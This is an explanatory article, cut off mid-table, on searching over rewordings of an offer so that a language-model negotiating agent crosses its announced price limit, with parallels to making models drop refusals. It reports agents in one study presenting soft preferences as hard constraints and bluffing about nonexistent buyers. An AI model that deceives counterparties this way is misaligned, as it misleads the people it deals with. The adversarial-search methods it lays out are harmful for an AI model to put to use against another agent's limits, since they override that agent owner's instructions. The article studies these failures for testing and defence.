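# Searching for a rewording that makes a language model abandon its decision or its negotiating limit

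## Announced limits and why an opponent would look for another wording

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now negotiate prices on behalf of people. A model can reply differently to two messages that offer exactly the same terms. An opponent can exploit this by automatically rewording one offer and sending version after version until the model agrees to terms it had earlier ruled out. The same method applies to a model's refusals of harmful requests, where researchers have measured repeated attempts most.

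Suppose the owner of a desk would rather keep it than sell it for less than $35. The owner leaves the sale to an agent, a language model with written instructions never to go below $40. A buyer offers $30, and the agent replies that $40 is its lowest price. The buyer's software then rewords the $30 offer. One version is shorter, another is more formal, another describes the payment as $40 less a $10 refund, and another adds a story about a tight budget. The agent refuses most of these versions but accepts one, and the desk sells for $30.

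The $35 is the owner's reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. The $40 is an announced limit, a threshold that the agent has declared it will not cross. Surplus is what a party gains from a deal over having no deal, so for a seller it is the price minus the reservation price. A buyer who gets the desk for $37 has moved the agent past its announced limit, but the owner still has a surplus of $2. At $30 the surplus is −$5, and the owner would have done better to keep the desk.

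Agents already make sales like this with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long marketplace for 69 of the AI company's employees, its model Claude interviewed each person about what to sell and for how much, and the answers went into the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without going back to their owners for approval. In parallel test runs, an agent on a smaller model asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35, while an agent on a larger model got $65 for the same stone. The $40 was only an asking price, and the drop was ordinary haggling. Some owners asked for a tough negotiator, but once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices, those instructions made no statistically significant difference to what their goods sold for, whereas the choice of model did.

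### How a model turns an offer into a yes or a no

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on all the text it has been given (the instructions, the earlier messages and the new offer). According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply, which contains an acceptance or a refusal, is complete.

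This procedure does not require the model to compare 30 with 40. Many models now write out such a comparison before they answer, but they generate that text by the same procedure.

The model and its instructions together form a policy, a rule that maps what the agent reads to what it does. Because the agent's reply is drawn at random, it accepts an offer of amount m in wording w with some probability p(m, w). A $40 limit that held perfectly would make p zero for every m below 40, whatever the wording. The buyer is looking for a w that makes p(30, w) large, but can also succeed by luck. If p(30, w) is 0.02, the same message sent to fresh copies of the agent will succeed about once in fifty tries.

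Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but not all of it. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, servers often process one user's prompt in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several kinds of graphics processor and found the variation negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The variation can therefore change a close decision, but an offer that the agent would almost never accept stays rejected.

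Plotting p against the amount shows where an agent's working limit lies. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this for twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the responder accepts or rejects it. In one version, the responder got a fixed 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants points should reject any offer below 40. Each model received offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each amount.

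R1-Distill, the only one of the twelve models with special training in reasoning, was also the only one with the right acceptance threshold. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B had a threshold of about 30, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points respectively. Qwen3-8B accepted in all 540 of its games, including offers of 10 when a refusal would have earned 40. Models of this size are poor evidence about the much stronger ones that companies now use as agents. But the results show that an acceptance threshold can be observed in a model's behaviour, and that it can be far from the one the payoffs justify.

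Refusals of harmful requests follow a similar pattern. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, varying only the temperature and the random seed. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, though inconsistent labelling accounts for some of these. Answers varied most where it was unclear whether the request was harmful. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89% of the requests about copyright, but for none of the 15 about self-harm.

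A refusal threshold and an acceptance threshold are therefore both ranges of inputs over which the probability of a yes rises from near zero to near one. Both result from training and instructions rather than from a number entered by a programmer, and other words in the message can shift them. Negotiation is easier to study because a sale at $30 clearly crosses a limit of $40, while deciding whether an answer complies with a harmful request requires judgment. Larsen's two judging models agreed on 89% of the answers that both labelled.

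### Why announce a limit at all

A seller might do better to keep a limit quiet if announcing it gives the buyer something to attack. But *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how announcing a limit can help the seller. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, any price between the two is better for both than no sale. Each would concede within that range to save the deal, and each knows that the other would too. The advantage then goes to whoever has visibly lost the ability to concede.

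Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will pay no more is useless, since the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,000 his surplus is $4,000. At $17,000 it would be 20,000 − 17,000 − 5,000, or −$2,000. He is now better off without the house at any price above $16,000, so the seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. The bet has lowered the buyer's reservation price from $20,000 to $16,000. Schelling distinguishes this from ordinary bargaining, in which the buyer only asserts a reservation price.

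Bets of this sort are rare, and the seller may pay the third party to cancel the bet. Using a bargaining agent is more practical. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months. A seller who knows this has no reason to argue with the agent. Schelling says the agent's instructions must be difficult or impossible to change, and the other side must be able to see that they are. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

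A language model with a price floor in its instructions is much like this agent. The buyer cannot edit the instructions, but usually cannot read them either, and so has only the agent's word that $40 is the floor. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and tracked a tactic they call preference hardening, in which an agent presents its user's soft preference to the other side as a hard constraint. One agent in their logs threatened to turn to other prospective buyers in a game that had none. A buyer who hears a firm $40 from such an agent has good reason to test it.

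The larger difference is that the directors' agent has no authority to sign at $16,500, while the agent selling the desk can complete a sale at $30 by writing an acceptance, even though the owner told it not to. Schelling also saw an advantage in being unreachable, since a bargainer who receives no messages cannot be persuaded to give way. But a language model has to read the buyer's messages to bargain, and each one becomes part of the text from which it computes its answer.

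### Arguing an opponent out of a commitment

Later in the essay, Schelling considers the person facing a commitment. A party that concedes loses more than money, because the concession can expose its earlier commitment as a fraud and make any new one hard to believe. The party therefore needs an excuse, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". Schelling calls this casuistry, and is more interested in what happens when a negotiator does it on someone else's behalf.

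A negotiator can show an opponent that he is not really committed, or that he has miscalculated what his commitment requires. The negotiator can also make the terms of the commitment unclear, so that the people the opponent answers to can no longer tell whether he has kept it. For example, a union that has staked its reputation on pay in line with "productivity" is in trouble once the other side shows that the word is ambiguous. An opponent who has already decided to concede a little needs only an argument that the concession is consistent with what he said before. Elsewhere in the essay, an employer replaces the wage figure with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. This gives a committed union a way out, and so weakens its commitment.

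These moves are the human precedent for a search over rewordings. Apart from the fringe benefits, which change the terms, they change the description but not the stakes. With the desk, the buyer might argue that the $40 floor was meant for desks in better condition, or that a price of $40 with a $10 refund respects it. Either way, the owner ends up with $30. A human negotiator tries a handful of such arguments, chosen with some sense of the other person, while software can try hundreds. A person who has turned down nine versions of the same $30 offer will remember them when the tenth arrives, but a fresh copy of the agent starts each conversation with the same instructions and no memory of the earlier offers.

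Schelling's reasons why excuses work probably don't apply to a language model. His union negotiator needs something to tell the members, but the desk agent has no members to face. It receives the excuse only as more text, which may make a yes more likely for reasons unrelated to saving face.

Schelling's advice on holding firm is not easy to follow either. He thought bare numbers made weak commitments, because nobody can say why a union should stand at $2.07½ and not slightly lower, so he preferred a principle that produces the number. But principles are open to interpretation, and an opponent can argue that a concession is consistent with them. Schelling was stricter about threats and wanted as little room as possible for judgment in carrying them out, which is hard to achieve with an agent that reads each offer afresh and composes an answer.

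### What the buyer can see of the target

The target is the model whose decision the opponent tries to flip. With black-box access, the opponent sees only the target's responses. With white-box access, the opponent also has its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks more broadly, as those where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and recognises a range of gray-box cases between black-box and white-box.

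A buyer with the weights and the instructions could run the seller's agent in private, compute p(30, w) for any wording, and work out which changes would raise it. A buyer in a marketplace normally has black-box access and must send real messages. Gray-box access, which falls between these, is also realistic. If the seller's agent runs on a model that anyone can download, the buyer lacks only the owner's instructions and can test wordings on a copy with guessed ones. NIST describes the general form of this attack, in which an attacker develops inputs on a substitute model and then uses them on the target.

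NIST divides black-box attacks into those that receive the model's confidence scores and those that receive only its final decision, which give the attacker much less information. Bargaining usually falls between the two. The buyer sees no probabilities, but if the agent refuses one wording and answers another with a counter-offer of $38, the buyer learns which wording is worth developing.

### The parts of the search

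The buyer's search starts with an equivalence rule, which sets what may change between versions of the offer. A paraphrase must keep the text's meaning. A payoff-equivalent restatement may describe the deal differently as long as each side gets the same outcome, as with the $10 refund. Context wrapping keeps the terms the same and adds arguments, appeals or claims around them. Without such a rule, the buyer could "succeed" by offering $41. Metamorphic tests, which check whether a program's outputs stay consistent across related inputs, depend on the same kind of rule.

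The buyer then needs a source of candidate wordings, which can be a person with a list, a set of templates, or a second language model that rewrites the offer.

The buyer uses a feedback signal to rank the candidate wordings. The simplest signal is whether the agent accepted, and the size of a counter-offer gives more detail. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) used only the opponent's average profit. The search is adaptive if the agent's earlier responses determine which wording the buyer tries next, rather than the buyer working through a list.

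Finally, the buyer has a budget, counted in queries. A query is one input sent to the target and the response observed. The budget runs out when the seller's side ends the conversation, when somebody else buys the desk, or when further tries would cost more than the $10 between the offer and the limit.

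## When two inputs count as equivalent

The buyer raises the offer for the desk to $38, which is still below the announced limit of $40, and the agent refuses. The buyer then tries three other messages. The first rewords the offer, the second offers $45 and asks for a $7 rebate, and the third repeats the $38 offer and adds a plea about the cost of moving house. The buyer would pay $38 in every case, but each message is equivalent to the original offer in a different sense.

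### One offer under three relations

"I'll pay $38 for the desk" and "My offer for the desk is 38 dollars" are paraphrases, since a seller who has read one learns nothing from the other. Exact paraphrases are harder to write than they seem. "$38 is all I can pay" adds a claim about the buyer's budget, and "I was thinking of $38" may not be an offer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoids paraphrases in its tests because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

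The $45 offer with a $7 rebate is a payoff-equivalent restatement of the flat $38 offer, because the seller ends up with 45 − 7 = $38 and the buyer is $38 poorer. It is not a paraphrase, since it describes two payments where the original had one. The equivalence depends on facts that the message leaves out. If the marketplace charges sellers 5% of the listed price, the flat offer leaves the seller with $36.10 and the rebate offer with $35.75. If the rebate is a coupon that the buyer may forget to send in, the seller can expect more than $38. If buyers forget more than two times in seven, the expected amount exceeds $40.

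The owner also has to say what the limit applies to. "Never below $40" probably means the money the owner keeps, but with the rebate offer, the receipt would show $45. An agent that accepts the offer may have followed its instructions literally, in which case the owner should fix the instructions too.

The plea is context wrapping. Jia and Liang built similar tests by taking a paragraph and a question about it, then adding a sentence to the end of the paragraph. They called the sentence compatible if it did not contradict the correct answer, so a system that understood the paragraph should have answered as before. All sixteen systems they tested did much worse with such sentences. People's scores fell by only 3.4 points when one of the sentences, picked at random, was added, which suggests that the additions were mostly harmless. The systems were far weaker than today's models, but the same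 design can be used for offers, with the terms of the deal in place of the correct answer.

### The rule as a formula

Software testers use metamorphic tests for programs whose correct output is hard to know. Each test checks a rule called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines this relation as a necessary property of a correct program. A violation therefore reveals a fault even if nobody can tell which output is wrong.

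For an agent that decides on offers, let f be its policy, x an offer and G the set of changes that the equivalence rule allows. The relation is then

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every g in G.

If G contains only paraphrases, the formula requires the agent to give the same answer to every paraphrase of the $38 offer. If G also contains pleas, adding a plea must not change the answer either. The agent's instructions stay fixed in both cases. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) imposes the same condition, because otherwise the outputs would not be comparable.

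An announced limit justifies the relation. Let u(x) be the amount that the seller keeps under offer x, and let r be the limit. The agent should accept exactly when u(x) ≥ r. If a change g does not affect the amount, so that u(g(x)) = u(x), the agent is comparing the same number with the same limit and should reach the same decision. All four of the buyer's messages have u = 38, and r is 40, so the agent should refuse them all.

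The limit rule demands more than the metamorphic relation. An agent that accepted all four messages would satisfy the relation but break its limit every time. Cho and colleagues, who had the correct answers for their test data, found that in about 27% of cases a model satisfied the relation but answered the original input incorrectly. The owner of the desk knows r and can check each sale against it, but a tester who cannot see the owner's instructions has to look for inconsistencies. The limit rule reveals more of these than equality alone. For example, an agent that accepts $38 with a plea and refuses a plain $39 must be wrong about at least one of them, whatever its limit is.

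Random sampling complicates the comparison because an agent can give two different answers to the same message. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes an "identity" transformation, which sends the problem again unchanged to measure how much the answers vary on their own. In the desk example, the buyer's wording matters only if the agent accepts the plea more often than it accepts repeats of the plain offer. A limit that should hold without exception is easier to test, because a single sale at $38 shows that the agent broke it.

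The choice of G can also affect what a result means. De Zarzà and colleagues gave seven models 19 science problems in eight versions, some with the facts in a different order and others with an academic or business setting. The version that disrupted every family of models added a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception. De Zarzà and colleagues included this change as a stress test and concede that it does not strictly preserve meaning, so a different answer to that version is weaker evidence of a fault than a different answer to a paraphrase.

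### Checking that a rewrite still says the same thing

A person can read four messages and judge whether they are equivalent, but software that generates thousands needs an automatic test. The tests in use are imperfect.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, took their test from machine translation. Their system translates a sentence x into Portuguese and French and back into English, which yields a probability P(x′|x) for any rewording x′. These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

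S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

A rewording counts as equivalent if S is at least 0.0008. Ribeiro and colleagues set this cut-off by asking crowdworkers which rewordings kept the meaning, then choosing the value that best separated those rewordings from the rest. A rewording could therefore pass even if the translation system rated it 1,250 times less likely than the original sentence. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the cut-off as 0.8, which would be a far stricter test than the one Ribeiro and colleagues ran.

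The score was sometimes wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues derived general replacement rules, such as "movie" to "film", from the rewordings that changed a model's answer, and showed experts twenty rules for each of two tasks. On average the experts accepted about 17 as preserving meaning in film reviews, but fewer than 9 in questions about pictures. Some of the accepted rules also work only for their own task. Changing "is" to "was" hardly matters when the task is to tell whether a reviewer liked a film, but in a negotiation it could turn a current offer into an expired one.

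Another common test uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These models often handle prices poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on retrieving texts by their numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity between numbers depended more on how they look than on their values for 19 of 24 models. Such a model may place $38 closer to $380 than to $41. An embedding test could then accept a rewrite that changes the price and reject the rebate offer, which doesn't change the net price.

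Researchers still set these cut-offs against human judgments. Ribeiro and colleagues had at least ten crowdworkers rate each pair of texts from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and counted a pair as equivalent if the median rating was 4 or more. Ratings depend on the question judges are asked. If they are asked only how similar two texts are, they may give a high rating to sentences that differ in one important word, such as offers of $38 and $48.

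Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed how much these tests matter, although their targets were small text classifiers that nobody would use as an agent today. They re-examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replaced words with synonyms until the classifier changed its answer. The replacements were meant to preserve meaning, but in one film review a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked judges to rate whether the changes had preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

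They then ran TextFooler's search again with stricter similarity cut-offs and a grammar checker, which excluded most of the rewrites that had succeeded before. The judges' ratings rose to about 4, while the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack because it used a looser definition of equivalence. When both searches had to meet the same constraints, GeneticAttack's did slightly better.

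### False alarms, and offers whose value can be computed

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations. Most require the answer to stay the same after a change such as a synonym, a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others require the answer to change, for example after a "not" is inserted, and so detect models that give the same answer despite a change that matters.

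They tested 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using question answering, sentiment analysis and two other tasks. All three models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They ran 561,267 test groups, each made up of an original input and its altered versions. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of the groups, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

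Many of these violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 of them by hand and judged that 62% were real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may differ somewhat. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad rewrite. One meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which left a question about Chile barely readable. Other false alarms arose when the software compared the answers, because it sometimes counted two ways of saying "unknown" as different, or "son" and "successor" as contradictory when both were correct.

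Rerunning a test does not filter out bad rewrites. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, 46% of the false alarms from bad rewrites failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. This is to be expected, since a model asked a different question will keep giving a different answer.

Cho and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software. A program that squares numbers must satisfy x² = (−x)². The tester can compute −x and compare the two results exactly, so any violation is a real fault. Equivalence between sentences can't be checked this precisely, because "replace a word with a synonym" is only a guideline and people can disagree about whether a particular synonym fits.

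Price offers can come close to the exact case. The decision is accept or refuse, so comparing two outputs is trivial. The input can be exact too, if the marketplace has buyers fill in a form with separate fields for the price and the rebate. Then u is the price minus the rebate, and a tester can produce any number of payoff-equivalent offers by arithmetic, such as 38 and 0, 45 and 7, or 60 and 22, without a paraphrase score or a panel of judges to confirm that they match. Some designs already separate the numbers from the prose. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a framework for haggling over freight rates in which conventional software computes every figure and the language model only writes the text.

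Even in free text, a dollar amount is easier to identify than a meaning. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read how much money one agent had promised another. On a random sample of 60 replies, the model's figures differed from those of human annotators by 22 cents on average, with up to $100 at stake. Conditions attached to an offer are harder to put a number on. If the buyer offers $45 and wants the owner to deliver the desk, u depends on what the delivery costs the owner, which the buyer can only guess.

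### When context is a good reason to change one's mind

The limit rule depends on the assumption that the plea adds no relevant information. That assumption needs a defence, because sensible people change their minds when they hear something new, and the way someone phrases an offer can be informative.

Psychologists have debated this question in work on framing effects, which the overview *Framing Effects* defines in the usual way as cases where equivalent descriptions of a decision problem lead to systematically different decisions. Many researchers take such effects as evidence that human choices are incoherent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, replied that this conclusion requires the descriptions to be information-equivalent as well as logically equivalent. Two descriptions are information-equivalent if a listener can infer nothing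 relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. For example, shoppers rate minced beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the first label may suggest that beef is typically less lean than this, and the second that it is typically less fatty. A shopper who prefers the first label may therefore be responding to relevant information.

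The rebate offer can carry a hint too. An owner may wonder why a buyer would write $45 less $7 instead of $38. Perhaps the buyer wants a $45 receipt to show an employer. An owner who would have accepted a flat $38 could reasonably refuse the rebate offer for that reason.

Added context can also justify accepting an offer. Suppose the owner is selling the desk in person and has no fixed limit. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody else will pay $42 this week. If nobody does, the owner keeps the desk, which is worth $35 to them. Refusing the buyer's $38 is then worth 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 35 = $39.20 on average, so the owner should refuse. Now the buyer points to ten identical desks for sale nearby at $36, the owner looks them up, and the chance of a better offer drops to 20%. Refusing is now worth 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 35 = $36.40 on average, so the owner should take the $38. The owner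 is not being inconsistent, even though the terms of the offer have not changed.

The agent's position is different because the owner told it never to go below $40. Accepting $38 breaks that limit even if the ten desks exist and the sale leaves the owner $3 better off. The agent can pass the news on to the owner, who can then lower the limit. An owner may want this arrangement even though it loses some good sales, because an agent that makes exceptions for good arguments gives buyers a reason to invent them.

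An owner can also give the agent discretion, in which case a concession is not automatically a failure. In the experiment by Sadab and colleagues, one agent held $100 and was told to prioritize keeping it, but could donate or invest money if it judged that reasonable, so giving away $20 broke no rule. Whether the other agent appealed for one person or for a group made no meaningful difference to the amounts. A concession made under discretion has to be judged by whether the context was a good enough reason for it.

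The plea about moving costs gives no information about the desk or other buyers. It is a reason to accept only if the owner wants to help people who are short of money, and an owner who wants that can say so in the instructions.

A claim about the market is relevant, but it must also be believable. In the example, refusing remains the better choice as long as the chance of a $42 buyer is above 3 in 7, or about 43%. By Bayes' rule, a claim can lower the owner's estimate from 60% to that level only if buyers are at least twice as likely to make it when no better offer is coming as when one is. A link to the ten listings easily meets this test because the agent can open it. An unsupported sentence about a weak market does not, because a buyer who wants a discount would write it whether or not a better offer was coming. An agent that has discretion and concedes to such a sentence has judged poorly,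 and if the claim is also false, the buyer has deceived it.

Automated search makes unsupported claims even weaker evidence. A buyer who writes a single message might mention the weak market because it is weak. A program that tries two hundred messages keeps whichever one the agent accepts, so the claim in that message is almost no evidence about the market for desks. By Sher and McKenzie's criterion, the message is then information-equivalent to the plain offer, or nearly so, and the agent should treat the two alike.

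The same objection is harder to answer for requests that a model might refuse. A nurse and a poisoner can both ask which dose of a drug is dangerous. The nurse's job is a good reason to answer, but the poisoner can also claim to be a nurse, and the model usually cannot check. Some requests have an unconditional limit, so added context should not change the answer. For the rest, there is no u to compute, so whoever scores the test must decide case by case whether the context should have changed the answer.

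## How far decisions move between equivalent versions before anyone searches

A buyer who rewords a $38 offer two hundred times gains nothing if the agent responds to every version the same way. Searching for a better wording can help only if the agent's response varies with the wording, and researchers can measure that variation using ordinary messages that nobody selected for their effect.

Human decisions vary in this way too. A responder in the ultimatum game who turns down a split leaves both players with nothing. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that responders turned down low offers more often when doing so was called rejecting the offer than when it was called reducing the proposer's payoff. The two labels describe choices with the same payoffs, but they are not paraphrases. Perhaps taking someone's money sounds harsher than declining a proposal. Language models learn from text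 that people wrote, so similar sensitivities in them would not be surprising, though the size and direction could differ.

### Early results from GPT-4

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built NegotiationArena, a platform on which two models bargain over several turns. In one experiment, they offered GPT-4 every amount from 0 to 10 units in an ultimatum game, twenty times each. It accepted practically every offer above zero. They then lengthened the game so that GPT-4 made a first proposal, the other player countered, and GPT-4 accepted or refused the counteroffer. A refusal still left both players with nothing, so the final choice had the same payoffs as in the shorter game. But GPT-4 now accepted small offers much less often than large ones. In the shorter game, it had sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name in its written reasoning. Bianchi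 and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the textbook answer and failed to apply it when the game looked different.

Bianchi and colleagues also raised the sum that the players split. The first player's share rose too, reaching almost 79% when the sum was $10 billion. They treat this as a bias because the rational strategy is the same for any sum. However, the remaining 21% is about $2.1 billion, and people reject fewer unequal splits when the stakes are high. The offers are equivalent only if we compare shares and ignore amounts. A cleaner test would change only the unit, for example by offering 3,800 cents for the desk.

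In another experiment, instructing one copy of GPT-4 to feign desperation and beg raised its payoff by 20% against a standard copy. This is weaker evidence about context wrapping because the begging copy also chose its own offers, so the gain may come partly from different terms. A copy told to insult its opponent won more ultimatum games, but its average payoff hardly changed because some games ended without a deal.

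### The same game in four languages

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same platform to compare games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. They tested all twelve ordered pairs of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Claude models) and ran each pair thirty times per language. The instructions for the Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi games had one extra line, which told both agents to speak and bargain only in that language. The rules, incentives, models and temperature stayed the same.

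Sinha and colleagues then repeated the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of that line, and once more with the line written in the target language and script. The table gives the percentage of proposals that the second player accepted.

| Language | Original line | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase | Native script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.9 |
| Hindi | 88.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 83.7 |
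| Gujarati | 84.4 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 68.9 |

Acceptance was highest in English every time. It was 23 points higher in English than in Punjabi with the native-script line, but only about 6 points higher in the original run. The difference between English and Hindi in the original run was not statistically significant.

The offers varied between languages because the proposer was also a model bargaining in the chosen language. In the original run, opening offers averaged 38 out of 100 in Punjabi and 43 in English, which could explain some of the extra refusals. With the native-script line, though, Hindi and Gujarati proposers opened at 46 and 45, above the 43 in English, and still met more refusals. Lower opening offers cannot explain those gaps, although later offers in the same game might. To isolate the effect of language on the responder, a tester would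 have to send the same offer in each language.

In the Punjabi row, acceptance fell from 86.7% to 70.0% when Sinha and colleagues paraphrased a single line of the instructions, while the average opening offer barely moved. That drop is larger than the original gap between Punjabi and English. Sinha and colleagues call the variation across prompts modest, which fits the English and Hindi rows better than this one. The original English games had no language line to reword, so the steady English figures don't show that English is immune to paraphrase. An opponent cannot edit the agent's instructions, so this variation matters more to the owner who writes them than to an opponent.

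Language made much less difference when the models haggled over a price. In every language, 97% to 100% of those games ended in a deal, and the split of the gains between buyer and seller did not differ significantly across languages.

### Gains, losses and auction rules

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, used tasks with a known best answer, so they could measure errors as well as inconsistencies. In their auction, three bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder has a private value for the item, between $0 and $49, which serves as a reservation price. The best strategy is to bid that value. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what they pay if they win, so bidding lower only risks losing a profitable item, and bidding higher only adds wins at a loss.

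Zhu, Shah and Parkes found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid $2.67 too low on average. They then changed how the instructions described the payoffs without changing the best bid. The average shortfall was $2.51 when the instructions presented every outcome as a gain, $3.44 when they gave the bidder a starting sum and presented outcomes as losses from it, and $3.40 when the bidder paid out of an initial endowment. The effects differed between models, and none of the three framings significantly changed the average size of the errors after correction for multiple comparisons.

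The same kinds of framing worsened decisions more in a second task, where models played students ranking four schools. The best strategy was to rank the schools truthfully, and under the standard description the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Most of the framings raised this error rate, and one that contrasted buying and selling prices raised it to about 12.6%.

Changing the auction procedure had a larger effect than any gain or loss framing. In the ascending version, the price rises step by step and each bidder says at every step whether to stay in. The same rule as before determines the winner and the price, but the average shortfall dropped to about $0.50, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. The desk agent also answers a yes-or-no question about a single price, so its task may be easier than the sealed-bid results suggest.

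The direction of the errors matters for an announced limit. A bidder that bids too low misses good deals but never pays more than the item is worth to it. An opponent who wants an agent to cross its limit needs wordings that make it bid too high, and the gain and loss framings did not do that on average.

### A high opening price

A rejected price can still affect the price the two sides agree on, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In games between two copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the seller's first price and the final price. But the sellers' costs varied from game to game, and a seller with higher costs has reason to open and settle higher, which could explain some of the correlation.

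Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran a more controlled test. They simulated 322 negotiations per condition over 161 items, each with separate target prices for the buyer and seller. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this.

The scores can be converted into a position between the two targets, where 0% is the buyer's target and 100% is the seller's. When two copies of GPT-4o negotiated without special instructions, the final price averaged 73%. When the seller opened high, it averaged 99%. The price also rose from 56% to 94% for GPT-4, from 41% to 85% for Llama 3 and from 69% to 97% for Qwen2.5. In one GPT-4o example, the agreed price for an apartment was $2,150 after an opening price of $2,550 and $2,450 after an opening price of $2,750.

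This is not a pure rewording, because the seller's opening offer differs. But accepting $2,450 gives the buyer the same payoff whether or not the seller first asked for $2,750. A sensible buyer might still take a high opening price as a hint that the seller's reservation price is high. The warning should remove most of that reason for shifting, since it identifies the opening price as a tactic. The warning reduced the shift by between a sixth and a half, depending on the model, and the remaining shift was statistically significant for all four models.

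Takenami and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are less susceptible to anchoring, but their results fully support this for only one of the two reasoning models. QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, lost less to anchoring than Qwen2.5 did, and lost nothing on average when warned. OpenAI's o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o when neither was warned, and did better than GPT-4o only when both were.

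After each deal, the agents filled in a satisfaction questionnaire, but the buyers' answers were not a reliable guide to how well they had done. In 32 of 50 GPT-4o cases that Takenami and colleagues examined, the buyer reported more satisfaction after a high opening price than without one, although the agreed prices were higher. An owner who asks the agent whether a deal went well may therefore get a positive answer even when the deal was bad.

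These buyers had a target price but no spending limit, so paying more than the target broke no rule. The experiment shows that the agreed price moves a long way, but not whether the same tactic would make an agent exceed a limit it had been told to respect.

### Limits broken with an ordinary opponent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyer agents not to exceed a budget and seller agents not to go below the wholesale price. Nine models played both roles in every pairing, with 50 products, five budgets and at most 30 rounds per negotiation. Each agent's opponent was another model told to get a good price, and nobody had optimised its messages. The table gives the percentage of all negotiations, including those without a deal, that ended with the limit broken.

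| Model | As buyer, over budget | As seller, below wholesale |
|---|---|---|
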